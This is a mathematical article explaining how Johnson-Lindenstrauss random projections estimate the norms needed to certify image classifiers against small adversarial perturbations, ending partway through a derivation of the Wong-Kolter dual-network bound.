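# Johnson-Lindenstrauss random projections for bounding the effect of adversarial perturbations on high-dimensional classifiers

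## Small perturbations, norm balls and the dual norm

Johnson-Lindenstrauss random projections are random matrices that greatly reduce the number of coordinates in a vector while nearly preserving its length. They are named after a lemma that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984. Machine-learning researchers use them, among other things, to estimate how much a small, deliberately chosen change to an input can affect the output of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes.

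Such a change is an adversarial perturbation. In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that trained classifiers make mistakes on slightly altered inputs. The changes to images were often too small for a person to notice. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on robust networks, that these perturbations take fairly little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. Testing a classifier on ordinary noise therefore reveals little about how it responds to them, and even tests on known attacks reveal little about untried ones.

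The alternative is to calculate the worst that any small perturbation could do. For a linear classifier, this is the size of the perturbation times the length of a weight vector. A similar calculation works for a deep network, but it requires the lengths of thousands of vectors that take a lot of computation to write out. Random projections make it possible to estimate those lengths without writing out the vectors.

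### Scores, margins and budgets

An input is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. For a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, $d = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$. A classifier computes one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. In a linear classifier, the score of class $k$ is $w_k \cdot x + b_k$, where $w_k$ is a weight vector and $b_k$ is a constant.

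The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. It is again linear in $x$, with weight vector $w = w_{\text{correct}} - w_{\text{rival}}$. The classifier is right when its margin over every rival is positive. (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, fold the rivals together and subtract only the highest of their scores. For calculation it is handier to keep them apart, since each rival brings its own $w$. CIFAR-10 then has nine margins per image.)

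Now add a perturbation $\delta$ to the input. The new margin is

$$m(x + \delta) = m(x) + w \cdot \delta.$$

So the whole question is how negative $w \cdot \delta$ can get. Without a limit on $\delta$ it can get as negative as one likes, so the question only makes sense once somebody fixes a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest size that $\delta$ may have. Size can mean several things. The three usual measures are

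$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The set of all inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ is a norm ball, and its shape depends on the norm. In three dimensions, it is a round ball for ℓ2, a cube for ℓ∞ and an octahedron for ℓ1. An ℓ∞ bound lets an attacker change every pixel at once, each by at most $\varepsilon$. An ℓ1 bound limits the total change, which the attacker may concentrate in one pixel.

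Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for using the ℓ∞ norm in particular. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier shouldn't react to changes too small for the file format to record.

Norm balls only roughly capture the changes that should not affect a classifier's output. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, mention specially made glasses that fooled face recognition and simple rotations that fooled image classifiers. Neither change is small in any of the three norms, so a guarantee over a small norm ball does not cover them.

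### The worst case for a linear score

The dual norm of $w$ is the largest inner product that $w$ can have with any vector of norm at most 1:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|u\| \le 1} w \cdot u.$$

Every perturbation within the budget is $\varepsilon$ times some $u$ of norm at most 1, and $-u$ is always available when $u$ is. Hence the lowest possible value of $w \cdot \delta$ is $-\varepsilon \|w\|_*$, and

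$$m(x+\delta) \ \ge\ m(x) - \varepsilon \|w\|_*.$$

We can find the maximum in the definition of the dual norm using Hölder's inequality: $|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p$ whenever $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The dual of ℓ2 is therefore ℓ2 ($1/2 + 1/2 = 1$), and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, taking $1/\infty$ as zero.

Under an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$, each $|\delta_i|$ is at most $\varepsilon$, so $|\sum_i w_i \delta_i| \le \sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Under an ℓ2 budget of $\varepsilon$, $w \cdot \delta$ equals $\|w\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is at least $-1$ and $\|\delta\|_2$ is at most $\varepsilon$, so $w \cdot \delta \ge -\varepsilon\|w\|_2$.

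An attacker can reach both limits exactly. Against ℓ2 the worst perturbation points straight against the weights, $\delta = -\varepsilon\, w / \|w\|_2$. Against ℓ∞ it ignores how large each weight is and uses only the sign, $\delta = -\varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$, so that every coordinate moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. One formula covers both. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, use it as a building block for a stronger attack:

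$$\delta_i = -\varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(w_i)\, \frac{|w_i|^{q-1}}{\|w\|_q^{\,q-1}}.$$

Setting $q = 2$ gives the ℓ2 attack, and $q = 1$ gives the ℓ∞ attack because the weights' magnitudes drop out. As $q$ grows, more of the budget goes to the coordinate with the largest weight.

Since an attacker can reach the bound, a linear classifier's margin stays positive for every allowed perturbation exactly when $\varepsilon < m(x)/\|w\|_*$. If this holds against every rival class, it is a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction for that input. Brau and colleagues call linear classifiers trivially certifiable in this sense, but add that a linear classifier with small margins can be certified only against tiny perturbations.

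### An example with three weights

Take $w = (3, 4, 12)$ and a margin of 5. The ℓ2 norm of $w$ is $\sqrt{9 + 16 + 144} = 13$ and its ℓ1 norm is $3 + 4 + 12 = 19$. The table below shows the worst case for a budget of 0.3 in each norm. For completeness, it includes the ℓ1 attack, whose dual norm is ℓ∞, here the largest weight, 12.

| Attack | Dual norm of w | Worst perturbation | Margin lost | Margin left |
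|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 12 | (0, 0, −0.3) | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| ℓ2 | 13 | (−0.07, −0.09, −0.28) | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| ℓ∞ | 19 | (−0.3, −0.3, −0.3) | 5.7 | −0.7 |

The ℓ∞ attack changes the prediction, but the ℓ2 attack does not. The classifier's safe radius is $5/13 \approx 0.38$ in the ℓ2 norm and $5/19 \approx 0.26$ in the ℓ∞ norm.

A budget of 0.3 allows smaller perturbations in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞, so this example doesn't show that the classifier is robust to ℓ2 attacks. The perturbation (−0.3, −0.3, −0.3) has Euclidean length 0.52, and an ℓ2 attacker with that budget could remove about 6.8 from the margin, which is more than enough to change the prediction. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) accounts for this difference by scaling the ℓp budget like $d^{1/p}$, which keeps the typical change per pixel the same.

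The example also suggests why random choice rarely produces these perturbations. Each of the three coordinates can move up or down by 0.3, which gives eight possible perturbations. Only one removes more than 5, and the next worst removes 3.9.

### Why dimension matters

With three weights the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are close, 19 and 13, but with thousands they can be far apart. The ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm is largest when all $d$ weights have the same magnitude $a$. The ℓ1 norm is then $da$ and the ℓ2 norm is $\sqrt{d}\,a$, so the ratio is $\sqrt{d}$, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. A vector with a single nonzero weight has a ratio of 1. Independent normal weights, a fair model of an untrained layer, have a ratio of about 80% of the maximum, or 44 for CIFAR-10.

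If each coordinate moves by $\varepsilon$ with a random sign, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about $\varepsilon \|w\|_2$. An attacker who chooses the signs can shift it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which is again $\sqrt{d}$ times as much when the weights are equal.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by this accumulation of small changes. Their cleanest test used logistic regression, a linear model for which the sign perturbation is exactly the worst case. Trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, the model misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 (on pixel values from 0 to 1). They also found that adding random noise during training barely helps. A deep network trained with random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ per pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images, while training on adversarial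 images reduced a similar network's error from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the damage to grow in proportion to $d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to $\sqrt{d}$. Designers normally start a unit's weights at a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$ so that its output doesn't grow with the number of inputs, and $d$ weights of that size have an ℓ1 norm of order $\sqrt{d}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the $\sqrt{d}$ rate holds for a wide class of networks before training. In their experiments it persisted after training, though it weakened when they penalised large gradients more heavily.

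### Why the norm is expensive in a deep network

Most parts of a deep network are nearly linear. The usual hidden unit is a ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. For a given image, each ReLU is either on or off, and with that pattern fixed the network is a linear function. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi et al., 2018) therefore describes a network by an effective weight vector that depends on the input. This vector is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, which backpropagation can compute. To a first approximation, the strongest attack of size $\varepsilon$ reduces the margin by $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the margin's gradient.

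For the linear approximation, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues assume that a small perturbation flips relatively few ReLUs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports markedly non-linear behaviour even within small perturbations, with more switching between linear pieces along the direction of an attack than along a random one, and concludes that the linear explanation of adversarial examples is false. That conclusion seems too strong, because crossing many boundaries between pieces does little harm to the approximation if the slope hardly changes at each, and the first-order predictions of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues closely matched the damage they measured. However, a close match on average doesn't prove that the approximation is accurate for any particular image, and a certificate has to hold at every point of the norm ball.

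The way to get one is to find a linear function that lies below the margin throughout the ball, and to apply the dual norm to that function. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, set out the standard version. If the margin is at least $a \cdot x' + c$ for every $x'$ in the ball around $x$, then by Hölder's inequality it is at least

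$$a \cdot x + c - \varepsilon \|a\|_q,$$

and a positive value certifies the image against that rival. The formula is the linear one again, with $a$ in place of $w$.

Handling a single vector $a$ would take little computation, but constructing it requires lower and upper limits on the input to each ReLU, because those limits determine whether the unit can switch. Each limit is a worst case over the ball, with its own effective weight vector with $d$ entries and its own dual norm. The limits in one layer depend on those in earlier layers, so the calculation has to proceed layer by layer. Beyond the first layer, the vectors also depend on the image, so each new image needs a new set. Each weight update during training also requires a new set.

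Wong and Kolter report that their method needs one pass through the network for each input dimension, plus another for each hidden unit whose limits lie on either side of zero. Their small network for handwritten digits took about five hours to train, with between a hundred and a thousand times the computation of ordinary training. They called the method completely infeasible for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, the follow-up by Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), used CIFAR-10 networks with 62,464 and 107,496 hidden units. At 3,072 numbers per unit, the smaller network would need about 192 million numbers for one image.

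Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input quickly gives a valid bound without the vectors, but the bound is very loose. Wong and Kolter found such bounds many orders of magnitude looser than their own. The detailed vectors are therefore useful, but they take too much computation.

The penalty term $\varepsilon\|a\|_q$ depends on the vector $a$ only through its norm, so we could plausibly save work by estimating the norm without computing all 3,072 entries of $a$. A decent estimate would be enough for many purposes, including training. For ℓ2 perturbations, we need to estimate the ℓ2 norm of $a$, and for ℓ∞ perturbations, the ℓ1 norm.

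## How Gaussian projections estimate Euclidean length

To estimate the length of a vector $a$, we can take its inner product with random vectors. Let $g$ be a standard Gaussian vector, meaning $d$ independent draws from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The inner product

$$g \cdot a = \sum_{i=1}^d g_i a_i$$

is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, and any such sum is again normal. Its mean is 0. The variances of the terms add up, and multiplying $g_i$ by $a_i$ multiplies its variance by $a_i^2$, so the variance of the sum is $\sum_i a_i^2 = \|a\|_2^2$. The standard deviation of $g \cdot a$ is therefore exactly the length of $a$. (The Cauchy distribution has a matching property for the ℓ1 norm, which is why it takes over for ℓ∞ perturbations.)

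A single product is a poor estimate, but the mean of $r$ squared products, each with a fresh Gaussian vector, is a good one:

$$\hat N^2 = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} (g_j \cdot a)^2.$$

The weight vector (3, 4, 12) from before has length 13. Its dot product with the draw $g = (-0.4,\ 0.7,\ 1.1)$ is 14.8, while its dot product with $(0.5,\ -1.2,\ 0.3)$ is 0.3 because the terms nearly cancel. Two more draws, $(1.0,\ 0.2,\ -0.9)$ and $(-1.3,\ -0.6,\ -1.5)$, give −7.0 and −24.3. The mean of the four squared products is about 215, so the estimated length is 14.7.

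If the $g_j$ are the rows of an $r \times d$ matrix $G$, then $\hat N$ is the length of the vector $Ga/\sqrt{r}$. This lower-dimensional vector is the sketch of $a$, and $r$ is the projection dimension.

With only three weights, it is easier to compute the length directly. Random projections help when computing $a$ takes much more work than computing its inner products, as in a deep network. If the slope of every ReLU is fixed, the weight vectors of all the units in a layer are the rows of one matrix, which is a product of the matrices of the layers below. Passing $g$ through those layers as if it were an input gives $g \cdot a$ for every unit in the layer at once. For CIFAR-10 with $r = 50$, this takes 50 passes, whereas computing the weight vectors in full takes 3,072, one for each input coordinate.

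### How far off the estimate can be

Dividing each product by $\|a\|_2$ turns it into a standard normal variable. So $r\hat N^2/\|a\|_2^2$ is a sum of $r$ squared standard normals, which has the chi-square distribution with $r$ degrees of freedom, mean $r$ and variance $2r$. Hence $\hat N^2$ equals $\|a\|_2^2$ on average, with a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/r}$. Taking the square root roughly halves a small relative error, so the relative standard deviation of the length is about $1/\sqrt{2r}$, regardless of $d$ and $a$. This is 10% at $r = 50$ and 5% at $r = 200$.

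Taking the square root also biases the estimate downward by about $1/(4r)$, or 0.5% at $r = 50$. The bias is small, but underestimating the norm makes the classifier look safer than it is. A certificate therefore needs a bound on the probability of a large error, and the standard deviation alone does not give a tight one.

Li, Hastie and Church (2007), in *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in l1*, derive such limits for the Gaussian case before turning to their main subject, the ℓ1 norm. Let $\eta$ be the relative error on the squared length. For $0 < \eta < 1$,

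$$\Pr\big[\hat N^2 \ge (1+\eta)\|a\|_2^2\big] \le \exp\!\Big(-\frac r2\big(\eta - \log(1+\eta)\big)\Big),$$

$$\Pr\big[\hat N^2 \le (1-\eta)\|a\|_2^2\big] \le \exp\!\Big(-\frac r2\big(-\eta - \log(1-\eta)\big)\Big).$$

The proof is short. Let $Q$ be the chi-square variable. For any $t$ between 0 and 1/2, the event $Q \ge r(1+\eta)$ is the same as $e^{tQ} \ge e^{tr(1+\eta)}$. Markov's inequality (a non-negative variable exceeds a level $c$ with probability at most its mean divided by $c$) then gives

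$$\Pr[Q \ge r(1+\eta)] \le \frac{E\,e^{tQ}}{e^{tr(1+\eta)}} = (1-2t)^{-r/2}\, e^{-tr(1+\eta)}.$$

The last step holds because $e^{tZ^2}$ has mean $(1-2t)^{-1/2}$ when $Z$ is standard normal, and the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \eta/(2(1+\eta))$, where $1 - 2t = 1/(1+\eta)$. Substituting this value gives $(1+\eta)^{r/2} e^{-r\eta/2}$, which is the first bound. The same steps with $e^{-tQ}$ give the second bound.

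Since $\eta - \log(1+\eta)$ is at least $\eta^2/2 - \eta^3/3$, and the lower tail is thinner than the upper one, both bounds fit into a single formula:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat N^2 - \|a\|_2^2| \ge \eta \|a\|_2^2\,\big] \le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{r\eta^2}{G_\eta}\Big), \qquad G_\eta = \frac{4}{1 - \tfrac23\eta}.$$

Let $\delta$ now denote the acceptable failure probability rather than a perturbation. Solving for $r$ gives $r \ge G_\eta \log(2/\delta)/\eta^2$. With $\eta = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 612 projections. An error of 20% in the squared length is about 10% in the length itself.

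The bound is conservative. A normal approximation to the chi-square distribution suggests that about 330 projections would give the same guarantee. At $r = 50$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the formula gives an upper bound of 1.3 on the probability of an error that large, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The true probability is about 31%. Fifty projections therefore usually give a decent estimate, but they are far too few for a 99% guarantee at this accuracy.

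### From one vector to many points

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma extends this from one length to all the distances within a set of points. For any $n$ points in $d$ dimensions and any $\eta$ between 0 and 1, there is a linear map $f$ into $r$ dimensions, with $r$ of order $\log n/\eta^2$, such that every pair of points satisfies

$$(1-\eta)\|x-y\|_2^2 \le \|f(x)-f(y)\|_2^2 \le (1+\eta)\|x-y\|_2^2.$$

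To prove it, take $f(x) = Gx/\sqrt r$. Because $f$ is linear, $f(x) - f(y) = f(x-y)$, so each distance after projection is the estimated length of one difference vector. There are fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs. By the union bound, the chance that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is below

$$\frac{n^2}{2}\cdot 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{r\eta^2}{G_\eta}\Big).$$

This is at most $\delta$ when

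$$r \ge G_\eta\,\frac{2\log n + \log(1/\delta)}{\eta^2}.$$

A random matrix then works with probability at least $1-\delta$, so a suitable map exists. For 1,000 points, $\eta = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, we have $G_\eta \approx 4.615$ and $2\log n + \log(1/\delta) \approx 18.42$, which gives $r = 2{,}126$.

The table shows the dimensions that these formulas give for $\delta = 0.01$.

| Task | η = 0.2 | η = 0.1 |
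|---|---|---|
| Length of one vector | 612 | 2,271 |
| All distances among 1,000 points | 2,126 | 7,895 |
| All distances among 1,000,000 points | 3,720 | 13,816 |

Increasing the number of points a thousandfold less than doubles the required dimension, while halving the error nearly quadruples it. The required dimension does not depend on the original dimension $d$. For vectors with a million coordinates, projecting to 2,126 dimensions reduces the dimension by a factor of 470. For CIFAR-10 images, the same projection reduces it by less than a third, and the dimensions required for $\eta = 0.1$ exceed $d$ in two of the three rows.

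The number of projections required for one vector does not depend on the logarithm of the number of points, because that term comes entirely from the union bound. The term returns if all the norms in a network must be accurate at once. For the 62,464 hidden units in the smaller CIFAR-10 network of Wong and colleagues, replacing $\log(2/\delta)$ by $\log(2 \times 62{,}464/\delta)$ raises the requirement from 612 to 1,886 projections per image, about three times as many.

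A linear map that nearly preserves lengths also nearly preserves inner products, since $4\,x\cdot y = \|x+y\|_2^2 - \|x-y\|_2^2$. Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, shows that $f(x)\cdot f(y)$ differs from $x \cdot y$ by at most $\eta\|x\|_2\|y\|_2$. This error is relative to the product of the lengths. If two vectors are nearly perpendicular, their inner product can be much smaller than this bound, and its estimate may have the wrong sign.

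### Simpler proofs and cheaper matrices

Johnson and Lindenstrauss (1984) introduced the lemma in *Extensions of Lipschitz Mappings into a Hilbert Space* as a tool for a problem in pure mathematics. They considered a function that sends $n$ points of a metric space into Euclidean space and stretches no distance by more than a factor $L$. They showed that it can always be extended to the whole metric space with distances stretched by at most a factor of order $L\sqrt{\log n}$. Their proof first uses the lemma to map the $n$ image points into about $\log n$ dimensions. Each coordinate can then be extended separately without further stretching, and the Euclidean norm is at most $\sqrt{\log n}$ (up to a constant) times the largest coordinate.

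Johnson and Lindenstrauss projected orthogonally onto a random subspace and then rescaled, and their proof relied on the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, needed only basic probability. They observed that the length of a fixed unit vector's projection onto a random $r$-dimensional subspace has the same distribution as the length of a random unit vector's projection onto its first $r$ coordinates. A random unit vector is a Gaussian vector divided by its length, so the remaining calculation is much like the one above.

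Dasgupta and Gupta require $r \ge 4\ln n/(\eta^2/2 - \eta^3/3)$, which comes to 1,595 for 1,000 points and $\eta = 0.2$. This is lower than 2,126 because it ensures success with probability only $1/n$ per draw, so they repeat the draw until a matrix works. Repeating the draw is fine for someone who has the points and can check the distances, but it doesn't help with the norms in a network, where checking an estimate would mean computing the norm it was supposed to replace.

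Piotr Indyk and Rajeev Motwani introduced the Gaussian matrix in 1998. According to Matoušek's *On variants of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma*, they noticed that the rows need not be orthogonal, so the matrix can be filled with independent normal numbers. In *Database-friendly Random Projections*, Achlioptas showed that the entries need not be normal either. In one version, each entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the other, two thirds of the entries are 0 and the rest are $\pm\sqrt3$, which makes the projection about three times as fast. Neither version needs more dimensions than Dasgupta and Gupta's bound.

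It is easy to see why two thirds is a natural stopping point. Let each entry be $+\sqrt s$ or $-\sqrt s$ with probability $1/(2s)$ each, and 0 otherwise. The entries have mean 0 and variance 1, so the squared product still has mean $\|a\|_2^2$. Its variance works out as

$$2\|a\|_2^4 + (s-3)\sum_i a_i^4,$$

compared with $2\|a\|_2^4$ for Gaussian entries. Random signs ($s = 1$) are slightly better than Gaussian entries and $s = 3$ is exactly as good. Beyond that the estimate gets worse, and how much worse depends on how concentrated $a$ is.

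Li and colleagues discuss matrices with $s = \sqrt d$, which are even faster and work well on data whose values are not too uneven, but have no worst-case guarantee. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is about 55. If $a$ has a single nonzero weight, each product is zero with probability 98%, and all 50 products are zero in about 40% of draws. Concentrated vectors are common in image networks, where a unit in an early layer typically has nonzero weights only on a small patch of the image. Most of the computation for these networks also goes into passing the random vectors through them, and a sparse vector generally stops being sparse after a layer or two. Very sparse matrices are therefore of little use here.

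Nir Ailon and Bernard Chazelle made sparse matrices safe to use by first spreading the vector's length over all its coordinates. They flip the signs of the coordinates at random and apply a fast Fourier-like transform, which preserves the length, then multiply by the sparse matrix. The transform takes on the order of $d \log d$ operations.

### Whether fewer dimensions could suffice

For estimating the norm of a single vector, the Gaussian estimator is as good as any random linear map can be, up to a constant factor. Freksen credits Kane, Meka and Nelson and, independently, Jayram and Woodruff with proving that any such map needs $r$ of order at least $\log(1/\delta)/\eta^2$.

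The question stayed open much longer for a set of points. Johnson and Lindenstrauss knew that $\log n$ was necessary for a fixed error, because the number of points that fit in an $r$-dimensional ball at least a fixed distance apart is at most exponential in $r$. Noga Alon later proved a lower bound within a factor of $\log(1/\eta)$ of the full bound. Larsen and Nelson (2014), in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction*, removed that factor for linear maps, but left open whether a nonlinear map could do better.

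Larsen and Nelson (2016) ruled this out for nearly all values of $\eta$ by a counting argument in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*. They take the coordinate unit vectors $e_1, \dots, e_d$ and add many vectors $y_S$, each the normalised sum of the $e_j$ with $j$ in a set $S$ of about $1/(256\eta^2)$ indices. The inner product of $y_S$ with $e_j$ is $16\eta$ if $j$ is in $S$ and 0 otherwise. Any map that preserves distances to within $\eta$ changes these inner products by at most $4\eta$, so the projected points still determine every set $S$. Specifying one such set takes on the order of $\log(\eta^2 n)/\eta^2$ bits. Larsen and Nelson show that order $r$ bits are enough to record each projected $y_S$ with the necessary precision, so $r$ cannot be much smaller than $\log(\eta^2 n)/\eta^2$.

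They conjectured that, for all values of $\eta$, the exact order of the required dimension is the smallest of $d$, $n-1$ and $\log(2+\eta^2 n)/\eta^2$. Alon and Bo'az Klartag proved that a lower order is impossible, and Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proved that a linear map can always achieve this one. Jain's method halves the dimension repeatedly, with errors whose sum converges. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol produced the key construction for each halving after Jain prompted it with a reformulation of the problem and pointers to related work.

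The improvement over $\log n/\eta^2$ is substantial only when $\eta$ is close to $1/\sqrt n$. Jain's map is also not useful for estimating unknown norms, because the construction adjusts the map to particular vectors, and anyone who has those vectors can compute their lengths directly.

### Vempala's book and the robustness literature

Work on robust classifiers usually cites these results instead of proving them. The standard reference is Vempala's short book *The Random Projection Method* (2004). Its opening chapter explains how to project and proves the basic properties, with a first version of the lemma on the second page. The rest covers applications to combinatorial optimisation (such as cutting and colouring graphs), learning theory, and information retrieval, which includes nearest-neighbour search and clustering.

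Wong and colleagues' main method concerns ℓ∞ perturbations, but they note that conventional random projections are enough for ℓ2 perturbations, and they cite the book for these projections.

Vempala's book predates the work on adversarial examples and does not cover it. In its chapter "Robust Concepts", a concept is robust if its examples lie well away from the boundary between classes, which makes the concept easier to learn after projection. This line of work, which goes back to Rosa Arriaga and Vempala, is relevant to classifiers that receive projected inputs.

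### The vector must not depend on the matrix

Everything above assumes that $a$ is independent of the random matrix. The proof uses this in its first step, where $g \cdot a$ is normal with variance $\|a\|_2^2$ because $a$ is fixed and $g$ is random. If someone picks $a$ after seeing $g$, the product can have any distribution.

For any fixed vector, nearly all Gaussian matrices give a good estimate of its length, but no single matrix gives a good estimate for every vector when $r < d$. A $50 \times 3{,}072$ matrix sends a subspace of at least 3,022 dimensions to zero, so the estimated length of every vector in that subspace is 0, whatever its true length. A vector chosen without knowledge of the matrix has essentially no chance of lying in that subspace, but an adversary who knows the matrix can deliberately choose one that does.

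Freksen points out that one can draw the matrix before the data exist, since it depends only on the dimensions and the desired accuracy. The data must still be chosen independently of the matrix. The lemma also covers any finite list of vectors, as long as the list is complete before the matrix is drawn. Taking $r$ of order $t\log(t/\eta)/\eta^2$ covers an entire subspace of dimension $t$, so one can safely choose any vector in that subspace after seeing the matrix. But if the subspace is the full input space, then $t = d$ and the projection no longer reduces the dimension.

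Training a network can violate the independence condition even without an adversary. If a training procedure penalises estimated norms and uses the same matrix throughout, the weights adapt to that matrix. The estimates can then fall because the weight vectors have turned towards directions that the matrix maps to zero, even though the vectors are no shorter. Drawing a new matrix at every step avoids this because the current weights do not depend on the new matrix.

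A less obvious dependence can arise within a single certificate. The limits for one layer help determine the weight vectors of the next, so if those limits are random estimates, the later vectors depend on the matrix used to estimate the limits. If the next layer reuses that matrix, the tail bounds above no longer strictly apply, though the estimates may remain accurate in practice. Using a new, independent matrix for each layer satisfies the bounds' condition again, but it requires sending new random vectors through all the layers below.

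## Certifying a ReLU network against ℓ2 perturbations

A certificate for a deep network needs a linear function that stays below the margin throughout the norm ball. Wong and Kolter construct one by relaxing each ReLU so that the worst case is easy to bound. Wong and colleagues replace the hidden units' norms with random estimates during training, which lets them train much larger networks to be certifiable. For ℓ2 perturbations, most of the estimates can come from Gaussian projections, but some terms need a different kind of projection.

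### Loosening the ReLU

Write the network as alternating linear layers and ReLUs:

$$\hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i, \qquad z_i = \max(\hat z_i, 0).$$

Here $z_1$ is the perturbed input $x'$ and the last vector, $\hat z_k$, holds the class scores. The margin over a rival class is $c \cdot \hat z_k$, where $c$ has a 1 for the correct class, a −1 for the rival and zeros elsewhere. An attacker looks for the $x'$ in the norm ball that minimizes this margin.

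The ReLUs make the exact minimum hard to find. If a hundred of them can each be on or off, there are up to $2^{100}$ patterns, each with its own linear function, and an exact solver may have to search many of them.

Suppose we know lower and upper bounds $l$ and $u$ on the input $\hat z$ of one ReLU that hold for every $x'$ in the ball. If $u \le 0$, the unit is always off and its output is 0. If $l \ge 0$, it is always on and its output is $\hat z$. Only straddling units, those with $l < 0 < u$, cause difficulty.

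For a straddling unit, Wong and Kolter drop the requirement that $z = \max(\hat z, 0)$ and allow any output that satisfies

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u}{u-l}(\hat z - l).$$

These three conditions describe a triangle. Its lower two sides are the graph of the ReLU, and its upper side is the line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$, which has slope $u/(u-l)$.

The triangle contains every output the real unit can produce and some it can't, so the smallest margin in the loosened network is no higher than the smallest margin in the real one. If the loosened network's smallest margin is positive, the image is certified against that rival. If it is negative, an attack on the real network may or may not exist.

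With an ℓ∞ ball, the loosened problem is a linear program, which existing solvers handle reliably (an ℓ2 ball makes it a slightly more general convex problem). But it has a variable for every activation in the network and must be solved separately for each rival class of each image. This is far too slow for training, so Wong and Kolter compute a lower bound on the optimal value.

### The bound as a backward pass

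Any minimisation problem has a dual, a maximisation problem in which every feasible choice of variables gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Wong and Kolter showed that here a slightly modified network run backwards from the output, called the dual network, produces a feasible choice. Rewriting the margin one layer at a time gives the same bound using only elementary steps.

Start with $\nu_k = -c$, so that the margin is $-\nu_k \cdot \hat z_k$. (The minus sign is a convention from the dual problem.) Going back through a linear layer changes nothing of substance:

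$$-\nu_{i+1}\cdot \hat z_{i+1} = -\hat\nu_i \cdot z_i - \nu_{i+1}\cdot b_i, \qquad \hat\nu_i = W_i^\top \nu_{i+1}.$$

We then reach a ReLU layer. Each unit contributes $-\hat\nu z$, which we want to bound from below in terms of the unit's input $\hat z$. The contribution is 0 if the unit is always off and $-\hat\nu\hat z$ if it is always on. For a straddling unit, the bound depends on the sign of $\hat\nu$.

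If $\hat\nu$ is positive, a large output hurts the margin, so we use the upper side of the triangle:

$$-\hat\nu z \ \ge\ -\hat\nu\,\frac{u}{u-l}(\hat z - l) = -\nu \hat z + l\nu, \qquad \nu = \frac{u}{u-l}\hat\nu.$$

If $\hat\nu$ is negative, a smaller output reduces the unit's contribution, so we need a line below the ReLU. The line $z \ge \alpha \hat z$ works for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Wong and Kolter choose $\alpha = u/(u-l)$, so $\nu$ is again $\hat\nu$ times $u/(u-l)$, but there is no constant term. Since $l < 0 < u$, $\nu$ has the same sign as $\hat\nu$, and we can write both cases as one bound. The unit contributes at least $-\nu\hat z + l[\nu]_+$, where $[\nu]_+$ is $\nu$ if positive and 0 otherwise.

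The appendix of Wong and colleagues reaches the same slope from the theory of conjugate functions. After replacing the ReLU with the upper line, they look for the largest value over $\hat z$ of

$$\Big(\frac{u}{u-l}\hat\nu - \nu\Big)\hat z - \frac{ul}{u-l}\hat\nu.$$

Because $\hat z$ is unrestricted, this expression grows without limit unless the bracket is zero, which requires $\nu = \frac{u}{u-l}\hat\nu$. The remaining constant is $-l\nu$, the same penalty with its sign reversed because the bound on the conjugate is an upper bound.

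After the last step back, only the input is left. Let $\nu_1$ be the vector that multiplies it. The smallest value of $-\nu_1 \cdot x'$ over the norm ball is $-\nu_1\cdot x - \varepsilon\|\nu_1\|_*$, by the definition of the dual norm. Collecting everything gives

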